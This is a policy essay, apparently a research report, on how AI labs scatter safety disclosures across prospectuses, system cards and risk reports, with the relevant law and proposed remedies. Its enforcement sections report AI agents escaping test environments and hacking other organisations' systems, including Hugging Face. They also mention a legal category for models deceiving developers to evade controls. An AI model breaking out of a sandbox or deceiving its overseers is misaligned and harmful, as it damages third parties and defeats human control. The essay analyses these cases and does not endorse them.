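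Chakravorti also compares the filing with a register of 103 AI risks compiled with Oxfam, and finds many missing from the filing. The examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had to label traumatic material. Chakravorti doesn't connect any of these cases to an Anthropic product, so their omission isn't surprising. Overreliance on AI and the loss of human skills are better examples, because both could easily affect the employees of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic mentions overreliance once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate risk statement for the public. The existing safety documents wouldn't fill this gap, since they are mainly about catastrophes.

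### Does so long a list bury the gravest items?

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) groups its risk factors under headings, including one for the company's unusual governance. The order of the headings in Mowshowitz's review roughly indicates where the gravest risks appear. If the review follows the filing's order, the risk factors start with model quality, computing power, staff, money, customers and rivals. Fears that AI will kill everyone come about halfway through, followed by misaligned behaviour. An earlier heading in the review suggests that Anthropic also mentions extinction before the risk factors begin.

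Companies in Chin and colleagues' research tended to list the risks they were more likely to suffer from nearer the top. If Anthropic did the same, it was telling investors that a shortage of computing power is more likely to cost them money than a rogue model is. Someone could reasonably believe this and still consider the rogue model far worse. But the pattern may not hold for AI risks, and Anthropic may simply have grouped its risks by subject.

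Readers noticed the warning about extinction even though it was in the middle of a 93-page list. Mills, Nolan and Ortutay all quoted it on the day of the filing. So did ABC News and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) a day later.

The length probably does more to hide smaller things. A reporter can search 240,000 words for "humanity" in a second, but to notice that a sentence about safeguards is weaker than a disclosure from August, the reporter would already have to know about that disclosure. The repetition that Mowshowitz complained about also encourages people to skim, so a single mention of overreliance is easy to miss.

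### SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published its prospectus on May 20. The risk factors in SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) run from page 26 to page 63 and have to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. If they averaged about 750 words a page, as Anthropic's do, they would total some 28,500 words, about two-fifths the length of Anthropic's. That leaves much less room for AI than Anthropic had, though the page count doesn't show how frank SpaceX was about Grok.

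SpaceX's prospectus and xAI's safety documents differ most clearly in timing. xAI released Grok 4 to the public in July 2025, six weeks before the date on its model card. People who buy SpaceX's shares have more protection than people who used Grok 4 in those six weeks, because a company may not sell the shares until its registration statement has taken effect.

Contradictions are also hard to find in xAI's statements, because a general warning in a prospectus can hardly conflict with results the company has never published, such as the data on automated AI research that the Future of Life Institute noted was missing. Readers can tell that a sentence in Anthropic's prospectus is softer than one in its risk report only because Anthropic publishes a risk report. Comparing what labs tell investors with what they tell the public is therefore most likely to reveal inconsistencies at the labs that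 disclose the most.

Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, discuss AI among the risk factors in their annual reports. Both earn most of their revenue from advertising, so an accident that could ruin Anthropic might cost their shareholders relatively little. One company can therefore have good reason to devote many pages of its filing to a danger that another, equally honest company covers in a paragraph.

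OpenAI's draft filing is confidential. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that OpenAI would make it public before Anthropic priced its shares. Investors could then compare how two labs with similar products describe the same dangers, without many of the differences that make SpaceX and Meta poor comparisons.

### Legal form, the audience's interests or concealment?

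The day after Maxwell's article appeared, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how lawyers would handle an IPO in which "we might cause the end of civilization" was a risk factor. The legal form of a prospectus explains much of the lawyers' wording. Risk factors describe harm to the investment, so a misaligned model appears there as a threat to the company's code and reputation. Lawyers also have reason to prefer "concerns have been raised" to "we believe", because the first is easier to defend in court and is accurate for a company whose employees disagree.

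The State of AI, a little-known site, adds that warnings about extinction used to do Anthropic very little harm and even helped its brand, whereas statements in a prospectus carry legal liability. One would therefore expect a prospectus to list many risks in cautious prose. Liability gives a company reason to include every danger it can think of, since a shareholder can't easily complain about a loss that the company warned of, and to avoid vivid language and estimates that a court could examine later.

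Legal form only partly explains why Anthropic used the first person to forecast that AI will transform every sector of the economy but avoided it when writing about extinction. Investors sue over promises that a company failed to keep, so a cautious lawyer ought to worry about "we believe" in an optimistic forecast as well. Part of the reason for the difference may be that companies customarily write more freely when they describe their business than in the risk factors.

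The audience's interests explain some of the rest. Most people who read a prospectus want to know whether the shares will make money, and Mowshowitz noticed that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Playing down the sacrifices is close to "brownwash", the understatement of good deeds that Kim and Lyon described. A company that only wanted to look safe would have boasted about those sacrifices. Playing down both makes more sense if Anthropic wanted to look like an ordinary investment. However, Anthropic states on the filing's cover that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, which weakens this explanation somewhat.

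The public doesn't always get the more alarming version either. In the foreword to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". She then gives cheerful examples, from new proteins to clinics in Burkina Faso. Someone who read only that foreword would be much less worried than someone who read the risk factors. Anthropic's most detailed accounts of danger, the risk report and the system cards, are public but written mainly for specialists.

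The evidence for concealment is weak. Anthropic included its most serious warning in the filing, acknowledged that its staff share the concern, and disclosed that four models had broken into real systems during tests. The estimates missing from the filing were already public. Jurkovic and colleagues had published METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment six days before the filing, so an investor who knew where to look could also find an outside opinion.

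Some critics accused Anthropic of deliberately leaving its third-quarter financial results out of the filing. Mowshowitz replied that the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too soon for full statements, and that he expected the results in the next amendment.

The sentence about safeguards that "may fail" is harder to excuse, because Anthropic knew by then that its filters had been off for months. Lawyers often describe risks as future possibilities out of habit, and one sentence can't establish a motive. Anthropic can still correct the wording before it sells any shares. If the final version keeps "may" and doesn't describe the eleven-month gap elsewhere, Anthropic will have given investors a less complete account than it gave the public.

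## Do disclosure rules prevent selective placement, and what would?

The new laws on frontier AI require labs to publish certain documents but mostly let them decide where to put each fact. Older laws against deceiving investors and consumers come closer to addressing placement, because a company can break those laws with true statements if it omits or obscures what readers need to understand the statements.

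### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must "clearly and conspicuously publish" their safety frameworks on their websites, and publish a transparency report there whenever they release a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework.

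The word "conspicuously" applies to the document as a whole. The law doesn't specify where in a system card the results belong, so a lab that puts its worst result on page 150 has still published it. The law also doesn't require the card to link to the framework.

A lab that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule would have been useful in April 2025, when OpenAI dropped its general promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models and left this out of its list of changes. But the lab is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it doesn't have to list its changes or keep the old version online.

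The clause most relevant to placement prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. In the invented example of the biology filter, the lab's blog post presented the switch-off as good news for customers and left out the promise to use the filter. California's attorney general could argue that this misled readers, even though every sentence was true. The lab could reply that it had published the other two facts and that the post was reasonable and written in good faith, which is a defence under the law. The attorney general would have an easier case against the broken promise than against the scattered disclosure, because a large developer also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework.

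In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of this kind of violation, claiming that the company had released a coding model with a high cybersecurity risk without following its own framework (Fortune, 2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

Labs send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to a California Legislature analysis. Labs may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.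 This makes it harder to remove information without readers knowing, but only from documents that the law requires.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Amendments had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A draft described in an earlier Assembly analysis would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law only requires labs to describe how they use outside assessors.

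Supporters see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, which officials check. They acknowledge that California still has to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and one of the advisers has joined OpenAI, but the report is fairly frank about the law's gaps.

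### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments in March brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

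New York could do more about selective placement than California because it has given rulemaking power to a new office in its Department of Financial Services (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Financial regulators are used to prescribing the forms companies file and what goes in them. If the office's powers allow it, it could require common headings or an index without a new statute.

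Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But each new law can add another document to a lab's disclosures. Anthropic already has a compliance framework alongside its scaling policy, and a lab that wrote a separate version for every jurisdiction would fragment its disclosures further while complying with every law.

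The European Union requires AI developers to disclose much more to its regulator than to the public. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

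A developer that follows the code sends the AI Office a full report on each model, including its risk assessment and its reasons for releasing the model. It has to publish only summaries of its framework and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summaries can leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar division in 2024. This arrangement largely solves fragmentation for the regulator, which gets the argument in one place, but the public may still see only true but scattered summaries.

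The Commission can also demand documents and fine a company for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, many times California's limit for a single violation.

### When a true statement misleads investors

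American securities law treats half-truths and pure omissions differently. The main antifraud regulation, Rule 10b-5, bans both untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make a company's other statements misleading.

The Supreme Court distinguished silence from misleading half-truths in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). A subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored heavy fuel oil, and a United Nations shipping agency had adopted a sulphur limit that threatened demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its filings, and its shares fell by about 41% when it later reported a drop in its storage business. Shareholders argued that SEC rules had required it to disclose the threat. The Court held unanimously that even when another rule requires disclosure, silence violates Rule 10b-5(b) only if it makes something the company did say misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated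 the difference by comparing a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake with one who admits only to having had dessert.

The decision gives companies a reason to avoid a subject altogether. Under Rule 10b-5, a lab takes less risk if it never mentions its biology filters to investors than if it praises them and leaves out an eleven-month gap. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash, pressure on half-truths can likewise lead companies to say nothing.

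A prospectus is subject to a stricter rule. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company left out a material fact that it had to include in its registration statement, even if the omission did not make any other statement misleading. The Court noted this difference in *Macquarie*. Courts decide whether an uncertain event is material by weighing both its probability and its magnitude, so a small chance of an enormous loss can be material.

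Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit over a flaw that had exposed Google+ users' data. Alphabet's risk factors had warned that such problems could happen. Its managers allegedly knew about the flaw when the company told investors that those risk factors had not materially changed. The sentence in Anthropic's prospectus that safeguards "may fail to operate as intended" is open to a similar objection.

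Anthropic would have a better answer than Alphabet, because it had already disclosed the gap in its August risk report. Courts consider the "total mix" of information available to a reasonable investor, and a company can argue that its share price already reflected the truth. This defence relies on the efficient markets hypothesis, and a judge who accepted it would treat placement as irrelevant. But in a 1989 case about Apple, an appeals court required the correction to reach the market with enough intensity and credibility to counter the misleading impression. An obscure page in a technical report might not do that. The defence also fits an IPO poorly, because no public market has yet priced the shares.

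Under the "buried facts" doctrine, a disclosure can be inadequate because of where a company places a fact. In *Kas v. Financial General Bankshares* (1986), a federal appeals court explained that this can happen when the company hides the fact in a very long document, or discloses it in pieces that a reasonable shareholder could not fit together. This is close to a legal description of fragmentation. However, the doctrine developed mainly around single documents, such as the statements companies send shareholders before a vote, and courts have often rejected buried-facts claims when the company stated the fact plainly in a sensible place.

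By that standard, Anthropic did not bury its warning about extinction, since several reporters quoted it within a day. A lapse that appears only in a risk report is instead an omission from the prospectus, so the question is whether Section 11 required Anthropic to include it.

### Is a system card a statement to investors?

A system card or blog post can count as a statement to investors even if the company wrote it for someone else. Rule 10b-5 covers deception "in connection with" buying or selling shares. In a 1968 case against Texas Gulf Sulphur, an appeals court applied the rule to statements a company makes in a way reasonably calculated to influence investors. The SEC has told companies that its antifraud rules cover their websites.

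The closest precedent for system cards is probably *In re Carter-Wallace* (1998), about a drug company that advertised an epilepsy medicine in medical journals. The court held that the advertisements could support a securities claim even though they were meant for doctors, because analysts might use such technical material to value the company. Analysts could use a system card in the same way, and a launch post reaches investors even more easily.

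To win, investors also have to show that the statement was material and that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless. The shareholders in *Carter-Wallace* eventually lost on the question of intent or recklessness. Section 11 is easier to use, but it covers only the registration statement, so it applies to a system card only if the company makes the card part of the filing.

Securities law even gives companies a reason to keep these documents apart. During an offering, a company can keep publishing its usual factual information for customers, but material outside the prospectus that promotes the shares may count as an illegal offer. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against linking a system card to a prospectus, even if the link would be helpful.

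### Lawsuits and inquiries

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But according to the complaint, for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment. The complaint's caption cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

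Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the allegations reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI withheld details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these claims, and some of the 80 cases may have been minor. If the claims are true, OpenAI withheld information that cross-referencing public documents would not have revealed.

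Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The complaint includes claims of deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Here too the accusation is mainly of withholding information, since Florida's attorney general said OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT (Fischer, 2026).

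The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month.

The FTC may have the best legal tool against selective placement. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, accurate information in the text may not remedy a false headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. A lab that put a reassuring claim in its launch post and the qualification deep in a system card might violate that standard. But the claim would have to matter to consumers, and many facts about catastrophic risk do not affect which chatbot people choose.

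The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters summarised on December 4. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the duty to report incidents may not apply to the tests.

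### Six remedies

Each of the main proposals makes public facts easier to notice, extract or combine with others. The table also gives a way to satisfy each proposal without helping readers much.

| Remedy | Main cost it lowers | How a lab could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|
| One indexed document per model | Awareness, acquisition | Use headings too general to reveal the bad results |
| Cross-references and change logs | Awareness, integration | Link to a whole report, or log a weaker promise as a clarification |
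| Standard templates | Integration | Fill every box with boilerplate |
| AI items in securities filings | Awareness, for investors | Decide that an incident is not material |
| A risk statement for the public | Awareness, integration | Describe efforts and leave out results |
| Outside audits | Integration | Limit what the auditor may examine |

An index would take the least work. For each model, a lab would keep one page that points to the test results, the edition of the framework that applied, the safeguards, the incidents and any outside reviews, with page numbers. A reader who started with Anthropic's August risk report could then find the Fable 5.1 card, which came out after the report. The lab would also have to keep the index current. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audit findings to expire when their key assumptions stop being true. The same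 rule would suit an index. For example, the July card for Opus 5 would carry a warning once Anthropic had raised the risk rating that the card relied on.

A change log lists only what the company chooses to include, and OpenAI's was incomplete. An automatic comparison of the old and new text removes that discretion, but it is useless after a complete rewrite like version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Numbering every commitment and keeping the numbers across editions would work better because a missing number is easy to spot. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, is a loose precedent because it requires documentation and traceability throughout a program's life, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

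### Templates and tagged data

Templates make documents from different labs comparable. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, offers one with eight categories, such as the threat model, the evidence of capabilities, the threshold and the safeguards. A reviewer rates a safety claim from 0 to 4 in each category and calculates a weighted total:

Score = sum of (category weight × rating ÷ 4)

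The weights add up to 100, and safeguards have the highest, 18. In a worked example, Samadi rates OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major releases 2 out of 4 for safeguards, which contributes 9 points. A redaction can earn partial credit if the lab explains it, while a fact the lab does not report earns little or nothing. Samadi rates separately how far outsiders can check the evidence, because a well-organised document can rely on tests that nobody else has seen. The weights are approximate, and two reviewers could easily disagree on a rating, but the scoring is useful because it shows where a lab has disclosed nothing.

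Companies can fill in disclosure forms mechanically. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear power in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. They recommend templates that make companies record difficult trade-offs and the reasons for their decisions. Such records are harder to fake than a checklist, though lawyers would probably resist them.

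From 2009, the SEC phased in a rule requiring companies to tag the figures in their financial statements with standard, machine-readable labels in a format called XBRL. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more numbers in their footnotes once they had to tag them in detail. Making facts easier to process can therefore change what companies disclose as well as what readers find.

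Blankespoor, Miller and White (2014), in *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the XBRL Mandate*, found that trading costs rose around annual reports in the first year of tagging, possibly because large investors learned to use the data before small ones did. Companies can also create their own tags when they think the standard ones do not fit, which makes comparison harder. Labs would have much more room to define their own categories, because safety tests are far less standardised than accounts.

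### Filings and a statement for the public

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want to add AI disclosures to forms that companies already file. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 American companies between November 2022 and September 2025. Of the filings with enough text, a language model classified about two-thirds as positive, and safety rarely came up. Companies most often reported AI news under Item 8.01, a voluntary catch-all, which suggests that they weren't sure where it belonged.

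Strauss and colleagues propose AI disclosure rules modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they believe made reporting faster and more comparable. A company would report a material AI incident within four business days under a separate Form 8-K item. It would also describe its AI strategy, risks, controls and oversight every year in a dedicated section of its 10-K, with machine-readable tags.

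An investor would then know where to look. But a company has to file only when an incident materially affects its own business, such as through a service failure or a costly correction for customers. When a Claude model broke into another organisation's systems, most of the immediate harm fell on that organisation, so Anthropic could plausibly have decided that its own investors did not need to know within four days. The forms also apply only to companies with public reporting duties, which is why Strauss and colleagues want to make it harder for large companies to stay private. Anthropic's IPO would give one lab those duties.

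Chakravorti's proposed "Public Risk Statement" would require Anthropic to tell people outside the company who checks its AI's work, and whether those checkers have the time, records and authority to overrule the AI. The proposal could build on Delaware law, which already requires public benefit corporations such as Anthropic to state periodically how they have served the people their conduct materially affects. Anthropic's existing statements describe effort more than results, and its upbeat *Public Benefit Report* shows how easily a new document could become advertising. A fixed set of questions, including at least one about what went wrong that year, would help.

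### Auditors with access to internal evidence

All the remedies so far rely on the lab's own account of what happened. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier AI, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They propose that independent auditors examine internal evidence, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, and publish conclusions that outsiders can use. Steven Adler, who spotted the change that OpenAI left off its list, contributed to the proposal.

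They define four levels of assurance. The lowest is roughly the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend that the leading labs soon reach the second, where auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out the top two levels.

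An auditor can put together facts that the public only sees separately, and can check whether the lab has withheld others. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation's risk by testing one part of it, a mistake that fragmented disclosure encourages. But a company can still choose a friendly auditor, pay for a narrow review and advertise it as a broad one. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against shopping for auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and a body to supervise auditors. Scope matters even when everyone is honest. METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, for example, was fairly light and covered only one part of it.

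### Do AI tools make placement harmless?

A language model can read a 186-page risk report in seconds and compare it with every earlier one. Readers can therefore find facts with almost no effort, and there is some evidence that language models also help readers understand them. *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023) used a language model to summarise companies' reports and conference calls. The summaries were much shorter than the originals, and their tone explained the market's reaction better than the originals' tone did.

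Integration is harder because the tool has to find the right version of each document. In an example from Samadi's framework, a "Deep Research" dossier, apparently produced by an AI research tool, gave the wrong date for OpenAI's framework and relied on an outdated edition of Google DeepMind's. Samadi caught both errors by checking the original files. A reader who trusted the dossier would have judged Google DeepMind by thresholds the company had since replaced.

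Small errors also add up. If a tool has a 95% chance of finding and correctly interpreting each of four facts, it gets all four right about 81% of the time. Its chance is zero if nobody has given it one of the four documents, or if a lab has withheld one of the facts. Someone also still has to suspect a connection and ask about it, or tell the tool to look for connections everywhere and then sort through the false alarms.

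Companies also adapt to machine readers. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) estimated that automated downloads of American companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process and used fewer words that the software would count as negative.

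The timing is fairly good evidence of intent. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in finance, and investors' software began to use it. Companies with many machine readers then used fewer words from that list, relative to negative words from an older, general dictionary. An improvement in their business would be expected to reduce negative words from both lists.

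Language models are harder to fool by swapping words, but a lab can test its own draft on them before publication. If a popular model's summary leaves out the bad result, the lab knows many readers will miss it. The lab could also use the test honestly, to check that the summary includes the important facts. Regulators could run the test too, on several models and with questions the lab hasn't seen.

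### The case against more disclosure

Disclosing some facts can help people do harm. If a lab announces that a biology filter is off, people who want to misuse the model also find out. California's legislators gave this kind of reason for keeping incident reports confidential. An index that made information easier for safety researchers to find would also make it easier for attackers to find, though a determined attacker already has a strong reason to read everything. The risk of misuse is a much stronger objection to publishing new technical details than to linking documents that are already public.

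Compulsory warnings also add length to documents that are already long. At 250 words a minute, an investor can read about 21% of Anthropic's risk factors in an hour. Another 10,000 words of warnings would reduce that to about 19%, and the investor might learn less unless the warnings were more useful than the text they no longer had time to read.

Audits and disclosure also burden companies. Good audits need expensive experts and take up safety staff's time, and disclosure can give away valuable information. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a separate California law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues add that governments that act too early may entrench policies that do not work.

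Liability may also discourage candour, because a lab's lawyers can reduce the risk of a misleading statement by advising executives to say nothing about catastrophe. A rule that punished every inconsistency would penalise labs that publish a lot, such as Anthropic, far more than one that published almost nothing. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith weakens its ban on misleading statements, but it protects a lab that publishes early and corrects itself later, as Anthropic did after its security tests.

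These objections are weakest against an index and a complete change log, which reveal no new secrets and add few pages. An audit is expensive, but it lets someone check a dangerous detail without publishing it. Another long public document is the hardest to justify, unless it replaces something people already have to read.
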